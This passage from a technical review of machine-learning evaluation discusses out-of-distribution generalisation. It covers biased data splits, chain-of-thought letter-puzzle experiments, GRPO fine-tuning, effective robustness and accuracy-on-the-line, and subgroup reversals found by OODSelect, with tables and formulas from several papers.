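This measure is zero if each function is equally common at each position in training and test. It is infinite if a function appears at some position in the test set but never at that position in training. Unlike the cosine between two centroids, it changes if the training and test sets are swapped. For example, with one position and two functions, training on an even mix and testing on a 90/10 mix gives 0.37, while the reverse gives 0.51. A similar measure compares the frequencies of adjacent pairs of functions. Accuracy fell steadily as the positional shift grew, even in models trained to write out intermediate results.

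Pruthi and colleagues also found that a new sequence may not be a new task. Two different sequences can have the same overall effect, for example because sorting a single letter changes nothing. The researchers therefore grouped sequences that gave the same output on at least a minimum share of inputs, and kept each group entirely in training or entirely in the test set. This matters most for models that give only the final answer:

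| Minimum share of matching outputs for grouping | Accuracy with no groups shared (%) | Accuracy with all groups shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 70 |
| 50% | 28 | 84 |
| 95% | 84 | 91 |

With the 95% rule, sequences that agree on 90% of inputs can fall on opposite sides of the split, and the models reach 84% accuracy on the test sequences. Accuracy falls to 4% with the 1% rule, which keeps even weakly related sequences on the same side.

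## Studies that apply several kinds of shift to the same model

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared controlled and distance-based splits on seven language tasks. For each task, they made both splits from the same dataset, trained the same kind of model on each, and checked which test score came closest to the score on newly collected data.

The new data were texts that a user would expect the model to handle. For example, a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* was tested on reports from the Xinhua news agency, and an emoji predictor was tested on tweets from the day after its training data ended. These texts are technically out of distribution, but the shift is mild. A simple classifier using only common words could tell the tagger's development text from the Xinhua text with 69% accuracy, and from the *Journal*'s own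 test text with 64%.

### Random, length and distance splits

The length splits put roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set, so every test sentence is longer than any training sentence. The distance splits aim for the largest possible Wasserstein distance between the training set $P$ and the test set $Q$. With $\gamma$ as the cheapest way of pairing their points, this average travel distance is

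$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Suppose a dataset consists of the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10. Splitting it into {1, 9} and {2, 10} gives a distance of 1, while splitting it into {1, 2} and {9, 10} gives a distance of 8.

No known method finds the best split of a large dataset in a reasonable time. Søgaard and colleagues therefore picked an example at random, put its nearest neighbours in the test set and trained on the rest. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the test set is far from the training data, because a starting point in the middle of the data has training examples on all sides. Züfle and colleagues avoid this problem by starting their cluster splits from the cluster farthest from the others.

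Most of the scores below are error reductions. They use the same formula as the normalised score for the majority task, with random guessing as the baseline. A model that gets 90% on a task where guessing gets 50% has an error reduction of 0.8.

| Task | Random split | Length split | Distance split | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probe: which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
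| Probe: whether two words were swapped | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation (compared with copying the input) | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. The length splits still overestimated it on five and the distance splits on four, although both were meant to be hard.

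### How much depends on two tasks

Søgaard and colleagues calculated the mean squared difference between the scores on each type of split and the scores on new data. It was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for distance splits. (The rows of their table give 0.013 for distance splits, which doesn't change the order.) They concluded that biased splits indicate real performance better than random splits do, and that several independent test sets are better still.

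Most of the advantage comes from the two probes, which test what a simple classifier can read from BERT's sentence embeddings. Across the other five tasks, the mean squared differences are about 0.005 for random splits, 0.009 for length splits and 0.004 for distance splits, so length splits did worse than random ones and distance splits did only slightly better.

The average also mixes units, because the row for translation quality is an error and the others are error reductions. Also excluding that row makes random splits the best, at 0.002 compared with 0.006 for length and 0.005 for distance. But only four tasks remain, and the distance splits do badly on them mainly because of emoji prediction, where they made performance look much worse than it was on the new data. Counting tasks avoids the problem of units, and distance splits were closest to the new data on four tasks, length splits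 on two and random splits on one. These counts give modest support for distance splits and very little for length splits.

The word probe probably does worse on long sentences because its task is harder when an embedding of fixed size has to keep track of more words. When Søgaard and colleagues held out sentences of randomly chosen lengths instead of the longest ones, the two probes scored 0.554 and 0.798, about as high as on random splits. Unfamiliar lengths within the training range therefore did no harm.

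A biased split only rearranges examples already in the dataset, so it can miss features that appear only in new data. Søgaard and colleagues trained headline generators on news from either 1994–1998 or 1999–2003 and tested both on news from 2004. Training on the older data gave a ROUGE-2 score (overlap in word pairs) of 0.161, compared with 0.208 for the newer data and 0.110 for copying the input. Using data five years older therefore removed about half of the advantage over copying. One reason was that news agencies increasingly wrote "US" instead of "U.S.", a change that neither a length split nor a distance split is designed to reproduce. Holding out the most recent headlines would test for this change directly.

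A split can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Removing one layer from the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the Xinhua text.

### Letter puzzles with three kinds of shift

Søgaard and colleagues couldn't control what BERT had seen in pretraining. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on letter puzzles. Each puzzle gives a short string of letters and a list of operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. The model writes the intermediate string and then the answer. For example, if it has to rotate and then shift APPL, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

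| Change | In training | In the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a pair of operations | the same pair | 100% |
| New combination | three of the four ordered pairs | the remaining pair | 0.01% |
| New operation | one operation, applied twice | the other operation, applied twice | 0% |
| New length | strings of 4 letters | strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. Some of these failures are weak evidence for that conclusion. If the symbol for "shift" never appears in training, no learner could work out what it means and solve the puzzle. The new combination is a fairer test because both operations are familiar. The models always got the intermediate string right and then almost always gave the wrong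 answer. But the training data contained only three combinations, so a model could learn each one as a separate routine, with little pressure to learn the operations as reusable parts.

Scoring the intermediate string separately from the answer showed that one success was misleading. Models trained only to rotate and then shift gave the right answer to every puzzle that asked for the reverse order, but their intermediate strings were always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could ignore the new order and still answer correctly. Reversing the string does not commute with shifting, and when the researchers added this operation, accuracy on the swapped order fell to zero.

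The length test has a weakness similar to that of the test of new combinations. All the training strings had four letters, so the training data contained no evidence that length could vary, and a model gave a four-letter answer to one five-letter string. Small errors compounding under exact-match scoring can't explain a fall from 100% to 0% after adding one letter. Performance at other lengths improved when Zhao and colleagues joined training texts and cut them into blocks, which exposed the models to more varied lengths.

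To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced between 5% and 30% of the symbols in the test questions. Accuracy fell gradually, and insertions lowered it the most. But many of these edits also changed the puzzle itself. One deletion turned a two-step puzzle into a one-step puzzle by removing an operation, so it changed the number of steps as well as the format.

New tasks and new lengths hurt performance more than noise did, but this ranking means little because the changes have no common scale. For example, adding one letter makes a four-letter string 25% longer, while 5% noise may change a single symbol.

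Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the test error. If no single error can cost more than $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\mathrm{TV} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected test error, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, and TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when their supports do not overlap. In the puzzles above, every test question lies outside the training support, so TV is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$. The error cannot exceed $B$, so the bound does not rule out any possible test error.

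### Does reinforcement learning help?

*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses similar puzzles to test whether reinforcement learning helps with shifts like these. GRPO is a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the others. For each kind of shift, the researchers pretrained models with 45 million parameters on 67 million puzzles. They fine-tuned these models on 2,000 examples of the familiar tasks, then applied GRPO with 1,000 examples of either the familiar or the new task.

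They also varied the new task's share of the pretraining data, from zero to a third (or to half in the test of new symbols). They call the new task out-of-distribution throughout, but when pretraining includes it, the shift is only a change in how often it appears.

| Familiar tasks | New task | No pretraining on the new task | Some pretraining on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 steps | 3 steps | 0%, even after GRPO | GRPO added 8 to 39 points |
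| 2 or 3 steps | 1 step | 0%, then GRPO added 6 points | GRPO added up to 36 points |
| 5 or 6 characters | 7 characters | 0%, even after GRPO | GRPO added up to 21 points |
| 6 or 7 characters | 5 characters | no gain in exact match | no gain in exact match |
| One set of symbols | A second set, same rule | 0%, even after GRPO | GRPO added up to 30 points |
| One operation, used twice | Both operations, used once each | 0%, even after GRPO | GRPO added up to 6 or 10 points, depending on the order |

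Without any pretraining on the new task, accuracy fell to zero under nearly every shift, so the shifts are better compared by how much exposure the model needed to recover. New combinations were the easiest to recover from. When they made up only 2.5% of the pretraining data, accuracy reached 75% before any GRPO.

The failure on shorter inputs comes from the scoring. Every input had eight positions, with plus signs filling the unused ones. Models given five characters got all five right but then wrote two plus signs instead of three, and exact match counted the whole answer as wrong. This happened even when five-character strings made up a third of the pretraining data. Fine-tuning, which used only strings of six and seven characters, may have trained the models to write fewer plus signs.

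Because of this padding, the test with seven characters doesn't use a longer sequence either. It puts a real character in the seventh position, which had always contained a plus sign. The fixed total length rules out some problems with position codes, but it also makes this a different test from one that uses sequences longer than those in training.

As with the unknown operation in the letter puzzles, no model could be expected to handle symbols it had never seen. A fairer test mixed the two sets of symbols in one string. The rule changes each character separately, so a model that has learned both sets has learned enough to solve the mixed strings. But the models performed poorly when a string contained even one symbol from the second set, and GRPO did not help.

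Ni and colleagues explain their results with a formula. Let $Q$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The probability of a correct answer at the theoretical optimum is

$$\frac{aQ}{(1-Q)+aQ}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

If $Q$ is exactly zero, it stays at zero. But for most of these experiments the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.005, which makes $a$ larger than $10^{86}$. The optimum is then close to 100% even if $Q$ is as small as $10^{-80}$, so the formula barely limits what GRPO could achieve.

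The practical limit is more likely the lack of rewards that *Cog-DRIFT* describes. If each of the 60 training steps used 64 questions with eight answers each, the model produced about 31,000 answers. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would have only a 3% chance of receiving any reward. This would also explain why GRPO helped with one-step puzzles that the models had never seen, because a model with a measured accuracy of 0% can still succeed occasionally, and one step is part of every longer puzzle. The gains on the hardest Countdown puzzles, where accuracy also started close to zero, fit this account.

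### Do the results apply to large language models?

Results from a model trained on only a few kinds of letter puzzle may not apply to one trained on much of the web. Both studies address this objection partly by varying model size. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures from their smallest models to their largest, and Ni and colleagues repeated the test of new symbols with a 500-million-parameter model. But a larger model trained on the same puzzles still gets no training on five-letter strings. The variety of the training data may matter more than the number of parameters. For example, Cai, Lee and colleagues found that a small language model extrapolated further on addition when it had more pretraining.

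Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their puzzles. Both solved every familiar puzzle. When puzzles combined familiar operations in new ways, LLaMA3-8B solved 8.52% and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01%. Neither solved any puzzle with an entirely new operation. After training on two-step puzzles, neither model solved any one-step puzzles, and the better one solved 0.26% of three-step puzzles.

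The fine-tuning is a more likely cause of the models' failure on single operations than a lack of ability, since models of this size could apply two operations in a row. It ran for 24,000 steps with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of a very narrow task, which could make a model produce two-step answers whatever the question. Before fine-tuning, the models gave random answers, presumably because the prompt didn't define the operation symbols. Explaining the operations in words and asking the original models to combine them would test their reasoning better. The experiment does show that narrow fine-tuning can leave a capable model unable to handle small changes, which matters to developers who fine-tune models for one purpose.

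Ni and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B on four ordinary benchmark datasets. Before training, they measured the model's perplexity on each dataset's text, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Accuracy before GRPO (%) | Accuracy after GRPO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 (competition mathematics) | 2.56 | 45.2 | 76.4 | 31.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 16.19 | 58.2 | 81.9 | 23.7 |
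| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 17.63 | 46.8 | 57.3 | 10.5 |
| PharmDB (drug data) | 41.35 | 57.9 | 63.1 | 5.2 |

The more predictable the text, the more the model gained. Four datasets would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and mathematical text may be easier to predict for reasons other than familiarity. The gains also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 1.4 points on Math500 but by 16.7 on PharmDB. Both patterns suggest that pretraining influences how much reinforcement learning helps, but they don't show that it sets a hard limit.

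As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, tests on commercial models can't easily settle the dispute because the models' training data are not public. If a model solves an unusual puzzle, a sceptic can always suggest that its training data included something similar.

### Measuring the distance of a controlled shift

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, made the distance measurable by listing every possible test item. They generated all arithmetic programs with one input and up to six operators, such as $\sin$, $+$ and $\sqrt{\ }$, and kept about 7 million valid ones. A small transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs and must write a program that reproduces them.

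Each program has two embeddings, both computed by fixed procedures rather than by a language model. The structure embedding summarises which small fragments occur in the program's syntax tree. The behaviour embedding summarises the shape of the program's output curve. For example, the programs $x$ and $x+x-x$ have the same behaviour but different structures.

With this design, the evaluator can choose whether structure or behaviour changes, then calculate how far each test program is from its nearest training program. A centroid similarity, as in BOSS, gives a distance but doesn't show which property changed. In the letter puzzles, the changed property is known, but there is no common scale for the size of the change.

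Voigt and colleagues began with changes in density, where every type of program can appear in both training and test data but with different frequencies. They sampled the programs in three ways: equally across distinct functions (the diverse set), evenly across behaviour space, and evenly across structure space. They trained models on a million programs from each sample and tested every model on 1,000 unseen programs from each. Since every test set has a model trained on matching data, their results also give the target drops. These are the scores with one attempt per problem:

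| Trained on | Tested on | Solved (%) | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Behaviour | 18.9 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| Diverse | Structure | 19.5 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Behaviour | Diverse | 9.9 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| Behaviour | Structure | 10.6 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| Structure | Diverse | 15.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Structure | Behaviour | 13.2 | 5.2 | 17.3 |

The researchers call the diverse training set the most robust because its score stays at about 19% on all three test sets. The target drops support a weaker version of that claim. The diverse model has the lowest average target drop, at about 5 points, compared with 9 for the behaviour-trained model and 11 for the structure-trained one. However, it scored 11.6 points below the behaviour-trained model on the behaviour test, a gap that is not visible from its steady score alone.

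Many programs compute the same function, so the training data could contain a different program for a function in the test set. In a stricter version, Voigt and colleagues kept only the shortest program for each function, and the best score in the density experiment fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. They attribute the fall to the removal of these equivalent programs, but the training set was also ten times smaller.

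To change the support, they drew a sphere around the centre of each embedding space that contained 80% of the programs. They trained models only on programs inside the sphere, then tested them on new programs from inside and outside it.

| Embedding used for the split | One attempt, inside (%) | One attempt, outside (%) | Ten attempts, inside (%) | Ten attempts, outside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
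| Behaviour | 13.1 | 13.1 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Structure | 18.8 | 13.0 | 41.6 | 30.5 |

Unfamiliar behaviour did not lower scores, but unfamiliar structure lowered them by 5.8 points with one attempt, a relative fall of about 30%. With ten attempts, the gap grew to 11.1 points. Larger models scored higher both inside and outside the structure sphere, but the gap between inside and outside scores did not close.

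A program just outside the sphere could still have a close neighbour just inside it, so the researchers measured the distance from every test program to its nearest training program. The programs outside were clearly farther away in both spaces. Those with unfamiliar behaviour were still no harder for the model, so distance alone doesn't predict failure. The same check showed that the density experiment's test programs, when sampled evenly across behaviour or structure, were also farther from the training data. This is a flaw in that experiment, because it changed distance as well as frequency.

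Voigt and colleagues also compared the programs that the models solved with those they failed. The two groups were about equally close to the training data on the diverse test set, but on the shifted test sets the solved programs were closer on average. The researchers suggest that large models may do well on coding benchmarks because their training data contain a near neighbour of almost every problem. Their experiment can't establish this, because it covers only short arithmetic programs and models that don't reason in steps before answering.

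The programs outside the structure sphere may also be inherently harder. Success rates were roughly the same for short and long programs, so length is probably not the reason, but other kinds of difficulty could be. A model trained on programs outside the sphere would provide the missing target drop, and Voigt and colleagues have enough of them to train one, about 1.4 million.

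## Whether robustness rankings of models carry over between test designs

Source and target drops measure how much performance one model loses under a shift. A developer choosing among many models also needs to know which is the most robust and whether another test would rank them the same way.

The drop in accuracy from in-distribution (ID) to shifted data is a poor basis for ranking models by robustness, because weaker models often lose more. Suppose a strong model scores 90% on ID data and 77% on shifted data, and a weaker model scores 80% and 65%. The weaker model loses 15 points and the strong one loses 13, but that difference may only reflect their ID accuracy. To judge robustness, an evaluator has to compare each model with others of similar ID accuracy.

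### Accuracy on the line

Researchers make this comparison on a plot with one dot per model, ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. They usually rescale both axes with one of two functions:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \operatorname{probit}(p) = \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both functions spread out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is a step of 0.75, while a rise from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41.

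On many datasets, the rescaled dots lie close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy $x$:

$$\rho = \text{OOD accuracy} - \beta(x), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b$$

Evaluators estimate $w$ and $b$ from a set of baseline models. With $w=1$ and $b=-1$, the line predicts 76.8% for the strong model in the example and 59.5% for the weaker one. The strong model is almost exactly on the line and the weaker one is 5.5 points above it, so the weaker model has greater effective robustness despite its larger drop.

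The strong model is still the better choice on the shifted data, where it scores 77% and the other model scores 65%. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method improves robustness beyond raising accuracy in general. Its value also depends on the baseline models, much as the ImageNet-C score depends on AlexNet.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced effective robustness and tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. In many cases, it found "little to no transfer" from robustness against synthetic changes, such as noise and simulated weather, to robustness against natural differences between datasets. Most training techniques of the time gave no robustness to the natural shifts, with the main exception being training on more data.

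Taori and colleagues argue that such comparisons must control for accuracy. A more accurate classifier tends to score higher on both blurred photographs and newly collected ones, so the two scores can rise together even if training on blurred images doesn't help with natural shifts. They also mention a contrary result from Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that training on synthetically altered images improved performance on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

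A year later, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that ID accuracy strongly predicted OOD accuracy on satellite images, wildlife photographs, a synthetic task about the position of objects, and variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small images). The relation held across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. It was weaker for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

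Where in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are strongly correlated, a developer can rank ordinary models by ID accuracy, and a robustness test adds little to that ranking. The test is still needed to measure the drop in accuracy, because OOD accuracy can be far lower than ID accuracy even when the two are perfectly correlated.

### Models with different training data

Comparing models on a single in-distribution (ID) test set is fair only if they were all trained on data like it. CLIP models seemed to have exceptional effective robustness when researchers measured their ID accuracy on ImageNet, which was not their training set.

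*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse which models look more robust. The paper compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the test set was drawn from YFCC. A model scores relatively poorly on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data, so the line relating ID to OOD accuracy predicts a low OOD accuracy for it, which the model can easily exceed.

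Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, $x$ and $y$, one for each training dataset:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b$$

These are the average effective robustness values over four OOD test sets, in percentage points:

| Models | ImageNet as the only ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
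| CLIP trained on LAION | 5.96 | −0.00 |
| OpenCLIP trained on LAION (not used to fit $\beta$) | 22.59 | 1.30 |
| CLIP trained on LAION, then fine-tuned on ImageNet with WiSE-FT (not used to fit $\beta$) | 8.29 | 4.68 |

The last two rows are the stricter test, because adding a variable always improves the fit on the models used for fitting. OpenCLIP's advantage nearly disappears on average, but the average combines 7.49 points on ImageNet-R with slightly negative values on two other test sets. The models in the last row, which blend the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, keep more than half of their advantage. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about these models because their training distribution is unclear.

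A value near zero means that the training data account for CLIP's advantage over an ImageNet classifier at recognising sketches. LAION contains many renditions, so a test set drawn from it presumably contains some too, and controlling for accuracy on that test set removes part of the advantage CLIP gained from training on renditions. Consistent with this, when Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on natural images only, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The method requires known training data, so evaluators can't apply it to most commercial models.

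### Lines, bends and V shapes in BOSS

In language tasks, the relation between ID and OOD scores is less regular. Yuan and colleagues produced models of varying quality for BOSS by changing their size, the number of training steps, the number of training examples and the number of adjustable parameters. They then plotted scores on each OOD test set against ID scores, and found three main patterns:

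| Pattern | Where it occurred | As ID scores rise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | all of sentiment analysis and named entity recognition, most of toxic language detection | OOD scores rise steadily, but more slowly |
| Piecewise linear | question answering | OOD scores rise slowly, then quickly |
| V-shaped | mainly natural language inference, such as MNLI to ANLI | OOD scores fall, then rise |

They attribute the bend in question answering to models first learning shortcuts that work only on the training dataset, and later learning the task itself. They suggest that the V shape appears because models of middling ability get better at a distracting task, such as spotting words shared by the two sentences, before learning to ignore it.

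The bend may partly come from the scale, because Yuan and colleagues fitted their lines to ordinary percentages. A straight line on the logit scale looks bent on a percentage scale. For example, with $w=1$ and $b=-2$, ID scores of 50%, 80% and 90% correspond to OOD scores of 12%, 35% and 55%. The OOD score rises by about 0.8 points per ID point between ID scores of 50% and 80%, and by 2 between 80% and 90%, with no change in how the model learns. Refitting the question-answering results on a logit scale would show how much of the bend remains.

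Rescaling can't remove a V shape, because both functions preserve order. But the ANLI scores lie between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among three labels gives about 33%, so the models in the V first do slightly worse than guessing and then slightly better. This fits the idea of a misleading shortcut, but the effect is small and none of these models could do the test.

For one pair of datasets the relation was purely negative, with models that were better at detecting toxic language in Civil Comments doing worse on AdvCivil, the perturbed version of the same data. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to models relying increasingly on shortcuts that the perturbations remove. The way they made AdvCivil may also have contributed. Their attack kept edits that fooled a trained model, and these are likely to fool similar well-trained models but may not fool a poorly trained model that makes different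 mistakes.

### Reversals hidden in an average

A positive relation over a whole test set can also hide a negative one over much of it. Suppose one X-ray classifier is 2 points less accurate than another on 77% of the images and 15 points more accurate on the other 23%. It is less accurate for most patients, but its overall accuracy is about 2 points higher.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a procedure called OODSelect to find such groups of examples:

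1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the same ID data, varying the architecture, pretraining and training settings.
2. Record each model's ID accuracy and which OOD examples it gets right.
3. Give each OOD example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent until they select about $S$ examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.
4. Measure the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

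The third step minimises

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(a_{\text{ID}},\, a_{\text{OOD}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where $a_{\text{ID}}$ and $a_{\text{OOD}}(s)$ are the models' accuracies on the probit scale and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for selecting the wrong number of examples.

In the chest X-ray experiment, models trained on four collections judged whether images from a fifth showed any abnormality. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 OOD images. On a selected 55,000 of them, it was −0.60 in the researchers' plot and −0.46 in their full results. On 40,000, it was −0.97. In the wildlife experiment, models trained on photographs from three camera sites were tested on a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 images and −0.77 on a selected 1,000.

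The next table gives the largest subset of each dataset for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusually weak models can't dominate it.

| OOD data | Selected examples | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
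| Online comments (toxic or not) | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

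Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, which is true for the X-rays and the online comments but not for every dataset. For hospital 5 and the sketches, models with higher ID accuracy still tended to rank higher on the selected examples. For the 1,000 wildlife photographs, the rank correlation was only −0.22.

### Would any search find a reversal?

A search through tens of thousands of examples will find some on which the better models did worse by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to tune the procedure and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. If the selected examples reflected only random errors, the models in the last group would not repeat those errors, and the correlation would be about as positive as on a random subset.

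Models with related architectures might share quirks, so the researchers also tried using each family, such as ResNets (a common type of image network), only for selection or only for testing. The negative correlation on X-rays weakened but did not disappear.

Together, these checks rule out chance as the cause of the strong reversals. They also rule out the Rasch model's assumption that models differ in only one ability. Under that assumption, a more able model is more likely to be right on every question, so no selection of questions could produce a lasting reversal.

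In a further control, random subsets kept a strongly positive correlation (0.84 for 55,000 X-rays), so testing on fewer examples was not the cause. In another, subsets of the most often misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, which the researchers take as evidence that they had not simply selected hard or mislabelled examples.

That last control is weaker than it looks. For subsets of up to 1,000 X-rays, the correlation was exactly zero, presumably because every model got every image wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. Some larger subsets had negative correlations, such as −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays, and a subset of 500 tissue images from hospital 5 had −0.51. The results for 40,000 X-rays are more convincing, with a correlation of 0.64 on the most misclassified images and −0.97 on the selected ones.

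Wrong labels can produce a reversal because a more accurate model disagrees with them more often. In a task with two classes, suppose a share $q$ of the labels is wrong and a model identifies the true class with probability $a$ on every image. Its expected score is

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,(1-a) = q + (1-2q)\,a$$

This falls as $a$ rises only if more than half of the labels are wrong. For 40,000 X-rays, that would mean more than 20,000 wrong labels, or 28% of the entire OOD set. Random mistakes on that scale are unlikely, but the hospitals could have used different rules for what counts as a finding. A model that learned the training hospitals' rules well would then be marked wrong wherever the new hospital's rules differ. Reliance on misleading features of the images, the explanation that Salaudeen and colleagues favour, would produce the same correlation. Radiologists could help to tell the two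 explanations apart by relabelling a sample of the selected images under the training hospitals' rules.

Vision-language models, which were not specifically trained on the ID data, had a correlation of 0.94 between their scores on the ID data and on the selected X-rays. This suggests that the reversal comes from what the other models learned in training. But if the vision-language models did little better than guessing, their scores on both sets could rise together just because some of them answered "no finding" more often.

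The selection also applies only to examples already in the test set, and the final check used new models but the same images. The selected X-rays differ somewhat from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the conditions recorded. For example, 68% had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full set, but this difference is far too small for a hospital to identify which new patients belong to the affected group. Another useful control would be to run the search on ordinary ID test data. If it found reversals of similar size there, the original reversals would have little to do with distribution shift.

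### Reporting by subgroup and severity

Selecting examples by distance did not uncover these reversals. When Salaudeen and colleagues chose the OOD images farthest from the ID data in CLIP's embedding space, ID and OOD accuracy often remained positively correlated, sometimes more strongly than on random subsets. An evaluator who ranked models on these images would therefore often get much the same order as on ID data, and would miss the groups for which the order reverses.

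Averages over perturbed data can also hide reversals in ranking. The vision transformer tested by Dünkel and colleagues did better than the other models on mild changes to a painting style but worse on strong ones. Evaluators should report results for each type of perturbation at each severity. For natural or similarity-selected data, they should report results for groups defined by recorded properties, such as the hospital, camera site or label source, and choose those groups before seeing the results. If they find a group by searching, they should confirm it on new models and new examples.

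### Ranking models without labels

Even a test broken down in this way requires labels for the new data, which developers often lack. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. When agreement on ID data is linearly related to agreement on OOD data, ID and OOD accuracy tend to be linearly related too.

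In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this method and nine others on 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. Some of the other methods use the models' confidence, and one checks how often a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. For each dataset, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted the method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

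| OOD data | Kind of shift | Average of ten methods | Effective methods | Agreement method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | corruption | 0.75 | 9 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | corruption | 0.58 | 4 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet-C | corruption | 0.47 | 2 | 0.74 |
| NICO++ | background | 0.71 | 9 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | 0.57 | 5 | 1.00 |
| iWildCam | camera site | 0.33 | 0 | 0.51 |
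| CelebA | subgroup of people | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | subgroup of patients | −0.25 | 1 | −0.53 |

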